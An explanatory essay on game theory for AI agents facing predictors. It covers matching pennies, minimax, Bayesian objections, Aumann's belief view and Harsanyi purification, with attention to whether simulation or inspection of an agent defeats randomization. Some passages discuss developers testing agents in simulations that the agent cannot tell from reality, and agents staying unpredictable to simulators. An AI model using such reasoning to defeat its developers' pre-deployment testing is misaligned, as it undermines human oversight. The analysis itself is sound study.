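# Should AI agents randomize when others can simulate or predict them?

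## What can another party know about what an AI agent will do?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. In some of these situations, a party does badly if the others can predict its choice. If a tax office audits on a fixed schedule, people can evade tax between audits, and if a shop holds its sales on the same date every year, customers learn to wait for them. The usual advice is to choose at random. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gives random audits and random sales as examples, and notes that people increasingly hand such decisions to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task on someone's behalf and choose their own steps. Other parties may be able to copy, read, or run such a program before they act. Whether random choice still protects the agent then depends on what they can find out.

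### Matching pennies

The simplest game in which predictability hurts is matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The loser pays the winner 1. Here the AI agent wants a mismatch, so its opponent has only to guess which side the agent will choose. The opponent is called the predictor, which means any party that forms an accurate view of the agent's behaviour before acting, whether by statistics, inspection or simulation. In the table, the agent's payoff comes first.

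| | Predictor plays heads | Predictor plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays heads | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Agent plays tails | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum and one player's gain is always the other's loss.

A pure strategy, such as "always heads", fixes one action for each situation. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as heads with probability 0.75 and tails with probability 0.25. The draw is the action that results when a player carries out a mixed strategy once, which in this example could be tails.

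A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. Osborne (2004) works out the best responses for this game in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*. Suppose the agent plays heads with probability p. If the predictor plays heads, it wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is 2p − 1. If it plays tails, its expected payoff is 1 − 2p. The predictor's best response is therefore heads when p is above one half and tails when p is below it. When p is exactly one half, both actions have an expected payoff of zero, so either is a best response.

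A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in matching pennies, because whoever loses would do better by showing the other side of the coin. Osborne shows that the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability one half.

The even mix also guarantees an agent an expected payoff of zero against any opponent. Nachbar (2023), in *Game Theory Basics I*, explains that every zero-sum game has a value, the average payoff that one player can secure no matter what the other does. In rock-paper-scissors the value is again zero, and players can guarantee it only by randomizing. Nachbar illustrates the risk of not randomizing with an episode of *The Simpsons* in which Bart keeps playing rock and his sister Lisa, who has noticed, plays paper.

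### What is different about software

People can test a copy of an AI agent before dealing with it, which they cannot do with a human. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that they can run several copies side by side, erase the agent's memory between trials, and read its code. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), gives an example of why this is useful. A company offers a customer an AI assistant to manage her savings, but she fears it will steal them. The company shares part of the code, so she can pay a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and learn what it will do. The example assumes that the assistant either cannot tell it is in the sandbox or cannot react to being there.

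Outsiders' access to the model behind an agent varies considerably. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that users can download some models in full, including the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. Other developers keep their weights private, but an outsider can often pay to use the same model and give it the situation the agent will face. That outsider usually lacks the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent's operator adds to each request and generally keeps hidden.

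*How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that anyone can look at a model's weights, but nobody has much idea what they mean. So for now, running a copy of an agent is a more practical way to predict it than reading its weights.

A habit in a model's weights can turn up in every agent that runs on the model, and Hadfield and Koh expect firms to use copies of the same agent within and across companies. Foster argues that experience against one agent could help an opponent against other instances, so wide adoption raises the value of learning a model's weaknesses. An opponent can therefore sometimes predict an agent the first time they play.

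### How a language model arrives at an action

Most current AI agents run on large language models, which already have a random step built in. As *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains, the model takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system then samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature changes how even the probabilities are, because the system divides every score by it before applying softmax. In the textbook's four-word example, the leading word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. In the limit, as the temperature approaches zero, the system always takes the most probable token.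 This is called greedy decoding, and with it the same model always produces the same output from the same text.

Suppose the prompt describes matching pennies and asks for a single letter, H or T. The probabilities of the two letters are the agent's mixed strategy, and the sampled letter is a draw from it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the system samples every token of that reasoning too, so different runs may reach different letters. The agent's mixed strategy is then the probability that it answers H, averaged over all the reasoning it could produce.

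Kovarik and colleagues, in their work on recursive simulation, suggest viewing a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, initial prompt and sampling settings. Someone who has all of these can work out the probability of each output. To work out which output the model will sample, they would also need the random numbers used in sampling, or the seed, the starting number from which a pseudorandom generator computes them.

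### Three grades of prediction

A predictor may know only the agent's past, or its probabilities, or the very action it is about to take. One formula covers the stakes in all three cases. Let r be the probability that the predictor guesses the agent's side correctly. The predictor wins 1 with probability r and loses 1 with probability 1 − r, so it earns on average

r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

per round, and the agent loses the same amount. At r = 0.5 the predictor earns nothing. At r = 0.75 it earns 0.5 per round, or 50 over a hundred rounds, and at r = 1 it takes the full stake every time.

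**Learning from past behaviour.** Another party can try to predict an agent from a record of what it did, without access to its code. Machines have predicted people this way since the 1950s. *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (Boing Boing, 2023) describes a "mind-reading" machine that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote about in a 1953 memo. The machine uses patterns in a person's earlier choices to predict secretly whether they will move a lever left or right. It scores a point if it is right, and the person scores if it is wrong. Bell Labs had a relay machine that played penny matching against people and other machines. The abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, which Bell Labs put online in 2009, presents it as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment.

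Take an agent that plays heads 75% of the time, each round independently of the last. A predictor who watches eleven rounds and then bets on whichever side came up more often will pick the correct side with a probability of about 97%. From then on, betting on heads gives r = 0.75 and 0.5 per round. Getting the overall frequencies right does not solve the problem either. An agent that strictly alternates plays heads exactly half the time, and it loses every round once the predictor has spotted the alternation. But if the agent draws evenly and independently each time, no record of past rounds helps, however long it is, and r stays at 0.5. (Foster found that none of the language models he tested could reliably produce prescribed probabilities without an outside source of random numbers.)

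**Knowing the probabilities.** *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stronger kinds of prediction. In its example, Bob sends a robot to play a game for him, and Alice can pay to analyse the robot first. In mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns the probability of each action the robot might take, but not which action it will choose.

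If a language model answers in one letter, a predictor who has the weights, prompt and settings can read the probability of each answer directly. If the model reasons first, the predictor can run a copy many times and count the answers. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate the probability of each answer to within about one percentage point. Developers can also use repeated runs to test an agent before release. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a developer who deploys an agent only if it acts as intended in simulations that the agent cannot tell from reality. If the agent misbehaves with some positive probability in each run, its chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. An agent that misbehaves 10% of the time would pass fifty runs about one time in two hundred. Repeated runs can therefore show how often a randomizing agent takes an action,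 but not whether it will take that action on a particular occasion.

In matching pennies, a predictor who knows p bets on the likelier side. Then r is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the predictor earns |2p − 1|. Against the 75% agent this is 0.5, the same as the patient observer gets, but the predictor earns it from the first round and needs no record. Against the even mix it is zero, so even someone who knows all of the agent's weights, prompt and settings wins nothing on average if the agent draws fairly and they cannot foresee the draw.

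**Knowing the draw.** In pure-strategy simulation, the predictor learns which action the agent will actually take. Then r = 1 and the predictor earns 1 per round whatever p is, so adjusting the probabilities does not help the agent.

Kovařík and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the difference between mixed-strategy and pure-strategy simulation. Bob sends a robot called Uniform-bot, which uses an internal random number generator to play each action a third of the time. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the three probabilities are equal, which doesn't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she learns the action itself and can win every game. Bob could instead choose at random, with equal odds, whether to send a Rock-bot, a Paper-bot or a Scissors-bot. Before Alice simulates the robot, each action is as likely as it was with Uniform-bot. But each of these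 robots can play only one action, so both kinds of simulation reveal it. The timing of the randomization therefore matters, because if Bob randomizes before sending the robot, Alice can learn its action from its probabilities alone.

Here is what the predictor earns per round in each case, once it has learned what there is to learn.

| How the agent plays | Predictor knows the past | Predictor knows the probabilities | Predictor knows the draw |
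|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strictly alternating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads 75% of the time, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heads 50% of the time, independently | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real predictors can fall between the columns. Suppose the agent mixes evenly, and the predictor foresees the draw in a fraction f of the rounds and guesses in the rest. Then r = f + (1 − f)/2, so the predictor earns 2r − 1 = f per round. A predictor who foresees half the draws therefore has r = 0.75 and earns 0.5 per round, the same as one who has noticed that an agent plays heads three times out of four. The agent that favors heads needs to even out its probabilities, while the agent that already mixes evenly needs to keep the predictor from learning its draws in advance.

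### Ways to protect the agent

One candidate is genuine random choice: the agent makes its draw at the last moment, from a source that the predictor cannot foresee.

Private information, meaning something the agent knows and can act on but the predictor doesn't know, can also make an agent hard to predict. For example, an agent could hold a secret list of random digits and play heads whenever the next digit is even. The list determines every move, so anyone who had it could predict them all, but to a predictor without it the moves look like coin flips. Replacing a mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on private information is called purification.

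The remaining option is to change the agent's payoffs slightly and keep the changes private. For example, the agent might get a tiny bonus, sometimes for heads and sometimes for tails, with only the agent knowing which. The predictor again sees a mixture, but this private information, unlike the list of digits, gives the agent a reason to prefer one action over the other.

All this assumes that the agent wants to be hard to predict. It does in a zero-sum game, because there the option to simulate benefits only the simulator, as Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023. But the customer with the savings may refuse to deal with the assistant unless she can check what it will do, and then the company loses the business too. The remaining questions are which of these protections works best against a predictor who knows the agent's past, its probabilities or its draw, and when the agent would do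 better to let itself be predicted.

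## Why would a rational player choose at random?

The oldest answer is that randomizing conceals a player's choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) established game theory as a field, worried that an opponent might find out a player's strategy. A player who leaves the choice to chance doesn't know it in advance, so even an opponent who understands the player perfectly can't know it either. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, call this the "classical concealment role of mixing".

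The argument rests on the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. One player can secure an expected gain of at least the game's value, V, and the other can limit the expected loss to at most V. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, point out that this holds even if each player knows the other's strategy. If the strategy is mixed, the opponent may know the probability of each action but not which action will be drawn.

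### A game in which the best mix is uneven

The best mix in matching pennies is fifty-fifty, but in some games uneven odds are safer. Karlin and Peres show this with a game called Pick-a-Hand. A hider puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two in his right. A chooser then picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. Here, the AI agent is the hider and the predictor is the chooser.

Suppose the agent uses the left hand with probability y. On average, it loses y coins if the predictor picks left and 2(1 − y) if the predictor picks right. A predictor who knows y will pick whichever hand is worth more on average. The agent therefore wants the larger average loss to be as small as possible, which happens when the two are equal: y = 2(1 − y), so y = 2/3.

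| How often the agent uses the left hand | Loss if the predictor picks left | Loss if the predictor picks right | Loss to a predictor who knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two times in three | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Half the time | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Against a predictor who knows the probabilities, choosing each hand at random half the time is no better than always using the left. The best probabilities cut the agent's average loss by a third, to 2/3 of a coin. The predictor can guarantee that average gain by picking left with probability 2/3, whatever the agent does, so the value of the game is 2/3 of a coin.

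Without randomization, a lot depends on who has to show their choice first. If the predictor had to name a hand before the agent hid anything, the agent would use the other hand and lose nothing. If the agent had to hide its coins in full view, it would put one in the left hand and lose it. Mixed strategies close this gap. Write G(x, y) for the predictor's expected gain when it picks left with probability x and the agent hides left with probability y. The minimax theorem is then

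max over x of (min over y of G(x, y)) = V = min over y of (max over x of G(x, y)).

On the left-hand side, the predictor announces its probabilities and then the agent replies, while on the right-hand side the order is reversed. V is the same either way, so a player who has found the right probabilities loses nothing by announcing them.

### The indifference objection

Suppose the predictor picks the left hand two times in three, as its optimal mix requires. If the agent hides one coin on the left, it loses that coin with probability 2/3. If it hides two on the right, it loses both with probability 1/3. The expected loss is 2/3 of a coin either way, so the agent does equally well if it always uses the left hand, always uses the right, or tosses a fair coin to choose.

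In every mixed equilibrium, including the one in matching pennies, all the actions in a player's mix have the same expected payoff, as Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein prove in lecture notes based on their 1994 textbook. If one action had a lower expected payoff than another, the player could gain by moving probability to the better one, so the mix would not be a best response. But if the payoffs are equal, the player has no incentive to mix, let alone in the right proportions. The agent's figure of two-thirds came from making the predictor indifferent between the two hands, and the agent has no reason to care about that as long as the predictor sticks to its own mix. Rajiv Sethi, in the encyclopedia entry *Mixed Strategy*, adds that randomizing is more complex and takes more thought than picking a single action, and asks what could sustain such an equilibrium.

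In a zero-sum game, the minimax guarantee partly explains why a rational player would randomize. An agent that always hides one coin in the left hand loses 2/3 of a coin on average only while the predictor keeps picking the right hand a third of the time. If the predictor notices and always picks the left hand, the agent loses a whole coin each round. Mixing protects the agent against that switch. But an agent that is sure the predictor won't respond doesn't benefit from this protection, and outside zero-sum games an equilibrium mix may not provide such a guarantee.

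### Do people really toss coins?

Game theorists have also doubted that mixed strategies describe what people do. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues that the conventional reading of "strategy" doesn't fit how theorists apply the word, and that this often causes confusion. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. The two-thirds probability in Pick-a-Hand could then be part of the considerations, and the plan could simply be "left".

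In their lecture notes, Osborne and Rubinstein accept that people sometimes randomize on purpose, as in poker bluffs, tax audits and shop discounts, but they doubt that a mixed equilibrium captures people's reasons. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know how often it audits, because this deters them. It therefore cares a great deal which probabilities it uses, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent. Children who play matching pennies with their fingers seem to be guessing what the other child will do, or trying to mislead them, rather than choosing at random.

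Robert Aumann raised a more practical doubt in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). He found it hard to accept that "serious people would base important decisions on the flip of a coin". He also restated the indifference objection. A player in equilibrium has to randomize only to keep the others from deviating, and "for himself, randomizing is unnecessary".

The probabilities can also be read as the share of a population that always makes each choice. In Osborne's version for matching pennies, half of the people who might take a given role always play heads and the other half always play tails. Nobody randomizes, but anyone who meets a random member of the population faces even odds. This works only while opponents can't tell which member they have met. Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot from the previous section form such a population, and Alice can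 beat any of them by examining the one she faces.

### The Bayesian argument against randomizing

The case against randomizing is even stronger in Bayesian decision theory, in which a person assigns a probability to everything they are uncertain about and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for them. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the general argument.

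Let p(s) be the probability that the player assigns to the opponent's action s, and let U(a, s) be the player's utility from action a when the opponent does s. The expected utility of a pure action is

EU(a) = Σ p(s) U(a, s), summed over the opponent's actions s.

If the player instead takes each action a with probability δ(a), the expected utility of that mix is

EU(δ) = Σ δ(a) EU(a), summed over the player's own actions a.

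The value of the mix is therefore a weighted average of the values of the pure actions. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so some pure action is always at least as good as the mix. If one action is strictly better than the rest, any mix that includes another action is strictly worse than playing the best one alone.

In Pick-a-Hand, suppose the agent thinks the predictor will pick left with probability 0.6. Hiding one coin on the left then loses it 0.6 coins on average, and hiding two on the right loses it 0.8. The "safe" mix, which uses the left hand two-thirds of the time, loses it about 0.67, so the agent should always use the left hand. All its options are equally good only if it puts the probability at exactly 2/3. Icard gives a similar example for rock-paper-scissors. Someone who thinks their opponent is even slightly more likely to play rock than paper or scissors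 should play paper, and any randomized choice is worse.

Opponents of this view can reply that the player may have no probability p(s) worth relying on. Icard describes a footballer about to take a penalty, who has kicked to the right the last three times. The goalkeeper may expect another kick to the right, the kicker may suspect this and switch to the left, and the goalkeeper may anticipate that too. The kicker has no time to work out a strategy that would reliably do better than even odds, and an even mix already gives him those. Icard accepts this as a good reason to randomize: when there's no more time to think and the best option in view involves randomizing, take it. He also quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for every randomized method there is a better method without randomness, though it takes more thinking. (Icard himself disagrees, because he shows that randomizing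 can help an agent with limited memory even if thinking costs nothing.)

### The premise that prediction breaks

The Bayesian argument uses the same p(s) for every mix the player considers. This is reasonable if the opponent's action doesn't depend on the player's strategy, but a predictor's action does.

If the predictor knows the agent's probabilities, p(s) must be replaced by p(s | δ), the probability that the predictor does s given that the agent uses the mix δ. In Pick-a-Hand, such a predictor picks left when y is above 2/3 and right when y is below it. As y rises from 0 to 1, the agent's loss falls from 2 to 2/3 at y = 2/3, then rises to 1. Averaging the losses from the two pure strategies with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, but the mix with those probabilities loses only 2/3, which is less than either pure strategy loses. Expected utility is no longer linear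 in the mixing probabilities, so we can't conclude that a mix is no better than the best pure action by treating its utility as an average.

Icard separates two ways in which an opponent's action can depend on the player's choice. The dependence is causal if the choice affects what the opponent does, as when a rival in rock-paper-scissors learns the player's probabilities before moving. Icard says that randomizing is trivially beneficial in such cases, and he sets them aside to ask whether it can help in others. The dependence is evidential if the choice has no effect on the opponent but carries information about what the opponent has done. For example, a rival may be unable to see the player's strategy but very good at predicting it. A player who notices an inclination towards rock then has reason to think that the rival has foreseen rock and will play paper. Several philosophers have argued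 that randomizing makes sense here too, since a rival who predicts that the player will randomize gains little from that prediction.

For an AI agent, whether a choice causes the prediction or is only evidence about it may depend on who is choosing and when. Suppose a developer fixes the agent's weights, prompt and sampling settings, and a predictor then runs a copy and places a bet. The developer's choice of settings causes the prediction. The agent starts reasoning only after the predictor has finished, so its decision can't change the bet, but its reasoning is still evidence about what the copy did because both run on the same program. The developer therefore has a straightforward reason to make the agent randomize, while the agent's own reason to do so depends on how decision theory should treat such evidence.

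The Bayesian argument applies better to a predictor who knows only the agent's past, at least for a single round, because today's draw can't change the existing record. But if the game continues, today's action becomes part of the record. The textbook section *Randomized Strategies* argues for randomizing against an intelligent adversary mainly because the adversary could easily learn any deterministic strategy over many repetitions.

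Prediction can also cause problems for a Bayesian player who doesn't randomize. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Bayesian Rationality and Correlated Equilibrium*, describes a game called Angels & Demons, in which an omniscient being flips a coin and reveals the result. On heads, it offers a fortune for choosing an honest life, but pays only if the person would also have chosen honesty on tails. On tails, it offers the fortune for choosing a dishonest life, but pays only if the person would also have chosen dishonesty on heads. Someone who optimizes each case separately will be honest on heads and dishonest on tails, and so will never get the fortune, while someone who makes the same choice in both cases has an even chance of getting it. Frahm concludes that when payoffs depend on what a person would have done otherwise, the person has to compare whole strategies instead of optimizing each decision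 separately. An agent facing a predictor who knows its probabilities is in the same position, because the payoff from hiding coins on the left depends on how likely the agent was to hide them on the right.

### The mix as the opponent's uncertainty

In Aumann's own solution to the puzzle about coins, the belief view, each player chooses a definite action, and the mixed strategy describes what the opponent thinks that player might do. In matching pennies, as Aumann puts it, each player knows very well what he himself will do. He assigns probability one half to each of the other's actions, and knows that the other does the same for his. John Harsanyi had taken a step in this direction in 1973, when he showed that small private variations in payoffs can make players look random from outside, but Aumann's version doesn't need these variations.

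The view also removes the indifference objection. If the mix is a belief, nobody needs a motive to carry it out. Each action the opponent considers possible only has to be a sensible one for the player.

Aumann makes this precise with a set of possible states of the world, each specifying everything the players might be uncertain about, including what every player does. A player knows their own action and perhaps some other facts, but usually not the others' actions. Aumann assumes that all players start with the same probabilities over the states and differ only in the information they have received since. If it is also common knowledge that everyone maximizes expected utility, their actions form a correlated equilibrium. This is broader than Nash equilibrium because it lets the players' actions depend on related signals, such as a coin toss that both can see. In a two-player zero-sum game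 this makes little difference, since every correlated equilibrium is made up of pairs of optimal strategies. The belief view therefore doesn't change the even odds in matching pennies or the two-thirds in Pick-a-Hand.

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Adam Brandenburger later showed that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows how likely the other thinks they are to take each action. Neither player needs to randomize or to know what the other will do.

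Some Bayesians thought the theory could establish even less. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that it puts no limits on what players may believe about each other, so game theorists should ask psychologists instead. Aumann replied that they had forgotten that a rational player must take into account how others reason about him. But his own results require the players to share the same starting probabilities, as one of his examples shows. In this zero-sum game, the first player can guarantee a gain of 1. If the two players may start from different probabilities, both can expect to win 3, because each thinks the outcome in his own favor has a probability of two-thirds, and at least one of them is wrong. An agent that is merely convinced of its own unpredictability could be making the same mistake.

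Osborne and Rubinstein object that the belief view predicts very little. It implies only that each player will choose a best response to the equilibrium beliefs, and in matching pennies both actions are best responses. It therefore doesn't tell an agent which side of the coin to show, or how to keep the other player believing that each side is equally likely.

### An opponent with no uncertainty left

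Suppose an agent plays Pick-a-Hand without randomizing. It decides where to put the coins by a long and obscure calculation, and outsiders think there is a 2/3 chance that it uses the left hand. A predictor with this belief expects to win 2/3 of a coin from either hand, the same as if the agent had used a random device. If the predictor then runs a copy of the agent in the same situation, it learns which hand the agent uses, and the agent loses one coin or two. The agent's mixed strategy consisted only of the predictor's uncertainty, so the simulation removed it without changing the agent.

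If the agent picks the hand at random at the last moment, using a source that the predictor can't foresee, running more copies only makes the predictor more certain that the probability is two-thirds. An agent whose code is open to inspection may therefore need to randomize to keep its opponent uncertain. Aumann was writing about people, who can usually count on others not knowing their minds. His practical doubt has less force for a language model, which normally samples its answers anyway.

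Aumann also considered a player who actually commits to a mix before knowing the result of the draw. He proposed treating the commitment as one more action the player can choose, and showed that this doesn't change the set of correlated equilibria. A developer who sets an agent's temperature and then releases it makes this kind of commitment. But Aumann's result applies when the other players don't see the commitment before they move, and someone with access to the agent may be able to see the developer's.

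If the predictor knows the draw itself, the agent loses whatever it has hidden. With probability y that is one coin and otherwise two, so its expected loss is

y + 2(1 − y) = 2 − y.

This is linear in y, so, as in the Bayesian case, some pure strategy is at least as good as any mix. The agent does best by setting y to 1 and always hiding a single coin on the left. It then loses one coin per round, whereas it would lose 4/3 with the mix that was optimal against a predictor who knew only the probabilities.

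The agent may not know which kind of predictor it faces. Suppose the predictor foresees the draw in a fraction f of rounds and knows only the probabilities in the rest. With the two-to-one mix, the agent loses an average of 4/3 coins in the foreseen rounds and 2/3 in the others, or (2 + 2f)/3 overall. If it always puts one coin in its left hand, it loses 1 coin per round whatever f is. The mix is therefore better when f is below 1/2, and above 1/2 the agent should stop randomizing and always use its left hand.

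## Can private information replace a coin?

Purification lets an agent look random without randomizing, and John Harsanyi based a theory of mixed strategies on one form of it in 1973. A game's stated payoffs leave out small things that matter to the players, such as a passing mood or a minor cost. Each player knows and acts on the small things that affect it, while the other player knows only roughly how large they can be.

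### A private bonus for heads

In matching pennies, the AI agent again wants a mismatch and the predictor wants a match. Suppose each player also gets a small bonus for playing heads. The bonus is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 0.1, and each player knows only its own.

Let p be the probability that the agent plays heads and q the probability that the predictor does. An agent with bonus b expects

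heads: (1 − q) − q + b = 1 − 2q + b

tails: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

so it plays heads if b is above 4q − 2. By the same reasoning, a predictor with bonus c plays heads if c is above 2 − 4p. Since the bonuses are uniform between 0 and 0.1, the chance that one exceeds a cutoff k is 1 − 10k. This gives two equations:

p = 1 − 10(4q − 2) = 21 − 40q

q = 1 − 10(2 − 4p) = 40p − 19

The solution is p = 781/1601, or about 0.488, and q = 821/1601, or about 0.513. The agent plays heads if its bonus is above 0.0512, and the predictor plays heads if its bonus is above 0.0487.

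Neither player tosses a coin. An agent with a bonus of 0.08 expects 0.054 from heads and 0.026 from tails, so it strictly prefers heads. It would be indifferent only if its bonus were exactly 0.0512, which has probability zero. This answers the indifference objection, because the agent has a reason for each choice and the choices still occur in the right proportions.

The odds aren't quite even because both players like heads slightly more than in the original game. The agent would always play heads if the predictor didn't play it a little more than half the time. As the bonuses shrink, both probabilities approach one half:

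| Largest possible bonus | Agent plays heads | Predictor plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.647 |
| 0.1 | 0.488 | 0.513 |
| 0.01 | 0.4988 | 0.5013 |

The cutoff is very sensitive to the agent's estimate of q. If the agent thinks q is exactly 0.5, its cutoff is 0 and it plays heads whatever its bonus is. If it thinks q is 0.525 or more, its cutoff is at least 0.1 and it always plays tails. Its play looks random only if its estimate is between 0.5 and 0.525, and with bonuses of up to 0.01, the upper end of that range drops to 0.5025. A developer could avoid the problem by writing the cutoff of 0.0512 into the agent, but then the agent would be following a rule instead of working out its own best response.

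### Harsanyi's theorem

The general result applies to games with any finite number of players and actions. It starts from a mixed equilibrium and adds a private disturbance to each player's payoffs. The disturbances must be independent across players and vary smoothly, so that no single value has positive probability. Then, whatever a player expects the others to do, the probability that two of its actions have equal expected payoffs is zero. Almost every type of a player, meaning the particular disturbance it has received, therefore has a single best action, so the disturbed game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

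Harsanyi proved that as the disturbances shrink towards zero, the frequency of each action in some sequence of these pure equilibria approaches its probability in the original mixed equilibrium.

This last step requires the original equilibrium to be regular, roughly meaning that a small change in the payoffs moves it only a little. In almost all finite games, every equilibrium is regular. The exceptions matter more than their rarity suggests, because games with several moves often have payoffs that are equal by construction, and some mixed equilibria of such games have no pure equilibria near them.

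### A secret roulette wheel

In 1982, Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal instead had players act on private signals that don't affect anyone's payoffs, like the secret list of random digits in the first section. Aumann called such a signal a secret roulette wheel (Greinecker and Podczeck, *Purification and Independence*, 2013).

*On the Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies in Games with Infinite Action Sets* (Hosoya and Yu, 2021) defines a pure strategy as an exact purification of a mixed one if replacing the mixed strategy with the pure one leaves every player's expected payoff unchanged, whatever the others do. The pure strategy is an ε-purification if the replacement changes every expected payoff by less than ε.

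A private signal can replace a coin only if it varies enough. It is usually assumed to be atomless, meaning that no single value has positive probability. An agent whose only secret is one fair bit can play matching pennies perfectly, but it can't do the same in Pick-a-Hand, where it should hide a coin in the left hand two times in three. With eight secret bits, it can assign 171 of the 256 equally likely values to the left hand, which gives a probability of 0.668.

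The signal also has to be independent of what the other players know. Radner and Rosenthal showed that matching pennies may otherwise have no equilibrium in pure strategies, even if both players' signals are atomless. Suppose the agent sees a number x and the predictor sees a number y, with all pairs in which 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 1 equally likely. The predictor then knows that x lies between y and 1. In equilibrium, it must think that heads and tails are equally likely, or it could win more than the value of the game. The values of x at which the agent plays heads would have to fill exactly half of the interval from y to 1, for almost every y. By subtraction, they would have to fill exactly half of every interval. No pure strategy can do this, because it picks either heads or tails at each x, and around almost any point a short enough interval then contains almost only heads or almost only tails.

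The agent can get very close, though, by dividing the range into a thousand stripes and playing heads and tails in alternate ones. A predictor whose own number is around 0.5 could then guess the agent's side correctly with a probability of at most about 0.501. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (Aumann et al., 1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that hardly changes anybody's expected payoff.

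Hosoya and Yu call their main condition "conditionally atomless", meaning that no single value of the agent's signal has positive probability given everything the other players know. Without this condition, some mixed strategies have no good pure approximation. For example, an agent that chooses heads whenever the clock shows an even second violates the condition if the predictor also has a clock.

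Private information can replace a coin even when other players know a good deal about the agent. Greinecker and Podczeck divide each player's information into a part that others may learn about and a part that stays secret. They prove that purification works if the secret part is rich enough and nobody can infer anything about it from the other players' secrets. For example, if others learn a thousand of an agent's million secret digits, the agent can still use the rest, as long as it knows which ones leaked.

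### Why the two methods conflict

An agent can't easily combine a private bonus with a secret signal. With only the signal, the agent is indifferent between heads and tails in equilibrium, so it loses nothing by following the signal. But if it also receives a bonus of 0.08 for playing heads, and the predictor plays heads with probability 0.513, following a tails signal lowers its expected payoff by 0.029. The agent therefore ignores the signal and plays heads.

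Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, proves in general that if players' preferences are even slightly private, it is irrational for them to act on information that doesn't affect their own payoffs, unless it helps them predict what the others will do. This is because, for any fixed behaviour by the others, almost every type of player has one best action, and such information can't change which one it is.

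Barton illustrates the result with a seller who knows which product suits a customer but cares only about profit. The customer agrees to follow the seller's recommendation only if the seller publicly burns an amount of money equal to the profit on that product. The seller then earns nothing whatever it recommends, so it has no reason to lie. If the customer doesn't know the exact profit margins, the money burned no longer cancels the profit, and one recommendation earns the seller the most. The seller makes that recommendation whichever product suits the customer, so the customer learns nothing from it.

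Similar problems arise when players have short memories. In a 1998 example by the economist V. Bhaskar, each generation of young people decides whether to support the old, having seen only what the previous generation did. One equilibrium sustains this support, but it requires young people who saw no support to randomize. If each young person has a slight private leaning for or against generosity, that leaning determines their choice regardless of what the previous generation did, and the equilibrium collapses.

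The designer of an AI agent can therefore rely on a secret list of digits only if the agent simply executes the rule. If the agent weighs up its options each time, any small preference it has will override the list. Barton's exceptions suggest making the agent's reward depend on the digit, for example by adding a small private bonus for heads when the digit is even and for tails when it is odd.

### When the secret leaks

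Either method can replace a coin toss only if the predictor can't see the agent's private information. A predictor can learn the agent's action by running a copy that contains the same bonus or list. If the agent receives its secret only after release, and the predictor's copy has a different one, the copy reveals only the probabilities of the agent's actions.

Even a predictor who knows only the past can win if the bonus never changes. An agent with a permanent bonus of 0.08 plays heads every round, and the predictor can easily spot that pattern. Harsanyi's theorem covers a single play of the game, so an agent that plays many rounds needs a new bonus each round.

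Partial leaks affect the two methods very differently. Suppose the predictor learns one bit, whether the agent's bonus is above or below 0.05, and the agent keeps its cutoff of 0.0512. The predictor bets on heads if the bonus is above 0.05 and on tails otherwise. It is wrong only when the bonus falls between 0.05 and 0.0512, which happens 1.2% of the time. Its probability r of guessing correctly is therefore 0.988, and it earns 2r − 1 = 0.976 per round, nearly the whole stake.

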